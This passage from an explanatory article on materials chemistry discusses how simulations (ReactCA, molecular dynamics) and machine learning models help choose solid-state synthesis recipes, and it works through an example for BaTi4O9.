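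Simulating the interface directly requires neither a list nor the assumption that the layer is disordered, since the atoms arrange themselves. But the method is still far too slow to simulate a powder recipe. The team's largest simulations had about three million atoms and covered up to one nanosecond, while a single BaTiO3 grain contains about 330 million atoms at the 0.1-micrometre radius that Karan's team assumes. Lithium also moves quickly even at room temperature, so its reactions start within picoseconds.

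A direct simulation of a small interface would show which phases begin to form, and researchers could add any new ones to ReactCA's list. A simple way to check the speeds would be to compare a general potential with DFT at around 2,500 K, where ions should move fast enough for short DFT runs to measure diffusion. The hotter runs in Zheng's database could provide the comparison.

### Other ways to choose a recipe

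Several other kinds of software help chemists make materials, but they answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesizability models | Can anyone make this material? | Composition, sometimes with crystal structure | A likelihood score |
| DiffSyn | What recipe might make this structure? | Desired structure | Temperatures, times and precursor ratios |
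| McDermott's competition scores | Which precursors favour the target? | Target and reaction energies | A ranking of precursors |
| Berkeley model | What will this recipe produce? | Precursors, ratio, gas and heating schedule | The phases that form, in order |
| Experiment-guided search | What should the laboratory try next? | Target, reaction energies and earlier results | The next recipe |

DiffSyn covers zeolites, porous crystals that chemists usually grow in hot water, so it doesn't compete directly with the Berkeley model. A similar model for powders would have the advantage of learning from what chemists did, including steps that nobody knows how to simulate. It would be weaker on unusual materials because there are few recipes to learn from. Chemists also publish far more successes than failures, so it would have little evidence of what doesn't work.

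The shortage of failures already affects synthesizability models. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models and found that they classify about 80 to 90% of known materials as possible to make. That isn't enough to show that they work, because a model that classified every material as possible to make would score 100%.

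Schlesinger and colleagues used energies to judge which materials are unlikely to be possible. For 2,495 published reactions, they first combined the driving force and McDermott's two competition scores into one number, where lower is better. The number was at most 100 meV per atom in 92% of the reactions, and 41% of the reactions used exactly the precursors that scored best for their target. They then had another AI model generate 2,673 new oxides. About 60% were more than 100 meV per atom above the convex hull, which makes them unlikely to be possible, but the four models generally gave scores that were too high.

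The barium-titanium results show that energies are an imperfect standard, and some materials beyond these limits may still be possible to make. But if a material is very unstable and every known set of precursors strongly favours a different product, a high score from a model trained on past successes is not a good reason to try to make it.

Experiment-guided search can start from an inaccurate prediction. Karan and colleagues cite a 2023 algorithm by Szymanski, Ceder and others that proposes recipes from reaction energies and revises them based on experimental results. It can correct a wrong guess, but each correction requires a furnace run.

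The fastest methods should come first. If each simulation took ten minutes, simulating all 82,985 BaTiO3 reactions from McDermott's study one after another would take about 19 months. A chemist could instead use the competition scores to reduce the list to a few dozen recipes, simulate those, and start an experiment-guided search from the best. Gallant and colleagues suggest a similar role for ReactCA as a "digital twin" of an automated laboratory, a simulation that runs alongside the real experiments.

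The experiments could also improve the simulation. One failed batch would rarely show whether an energy, a melting point or a K_D was wrong, so the laboratory would need to record the intermediates as well as the final product.

### Choosing a recipe for BaTi4O9

Suppose a chemist wants to make BaTi4O9, which was not a target in any of the four published tests. The chemist might compare three ratios of BaO to TiO2 (1:3.8, 1:4 and 1:4.2) under four heating schedules, which makes 12 recipes. Simulating each recipe from ten random starting grids would require 120 simulations, which would take 20 hours on one computer at ten minutes each.

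The grid has to be large enough to distinguish similar ratios. On a grid of 15 cells per side, changing the ratio from 1:4 to 1:4.2 replaces about 30 of the 3,375 cells. If the program fills each cell independently, chance alone would typically change the number of BaO cells by about 25. Doubling the length of each side would raise the difference to about 250 cells and the chance variation to only about 70.

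A recipe in which BaTi4O9 stays above 90% for a long stretch would be safer than one in which it briefly reaches 98%. In the published 1:5 simulation, BaTi4O9 peaks and then disappears, and without a real timescale a chemist couldn't know when to stop the furnace. The chemist should also vary K_D and the estimated melting points within their uncertainties, and prefer a recipe that does well throughout those ranges.

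In the laboratory, the chemist would probably use BaCO3 instead of BaO and put a thermocouple next to the powder. Samples taken after 1, 4 and 16 hours would be a good choice because a layer that grows by diffusion should double in thickness between samples. X-ray measurements of each sample would show whether the phases appear in the predicted order.

It would also be worth making one poorly ranked recipe for comparison. If it and the better-ranked recipe give equally pure BaTi4O9, the ranking was no help. If the better-ranked recipe leaves unreacted TiO2 and phases with more barium than BaTi4O9, it probably needs more time or heat. An impurity that never appeared in the simulation would suggest that the model is missing a phase or uses a wrong energy or K_D, and more heating might not remove it.

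### Code and data

Much of this is possible with public software. ReactCA's Python library, *rxn-ca*, from the GitHub account mcgalcode, has optional tools that search recipes automatically. They either use earlier simulations to choose the next recipe to simulate (Bayesian optimization) or repeatedly combine and alter the best recipes (genetic optimization).

Besides py-OATS, Karan and colleagues have released their DFT and molecular dynamics workflows in the public package atomate2. Their data are on the repository figshare, but for the simulations the article lists only the first and last frame of each trajectory. Those frames aren't enough to recalculate a transport coefficient, which depends on how the ions moved in between. Checking that step from the beginning would require rerunning the simulations. The article's data statement doesn't mention the trained potential.
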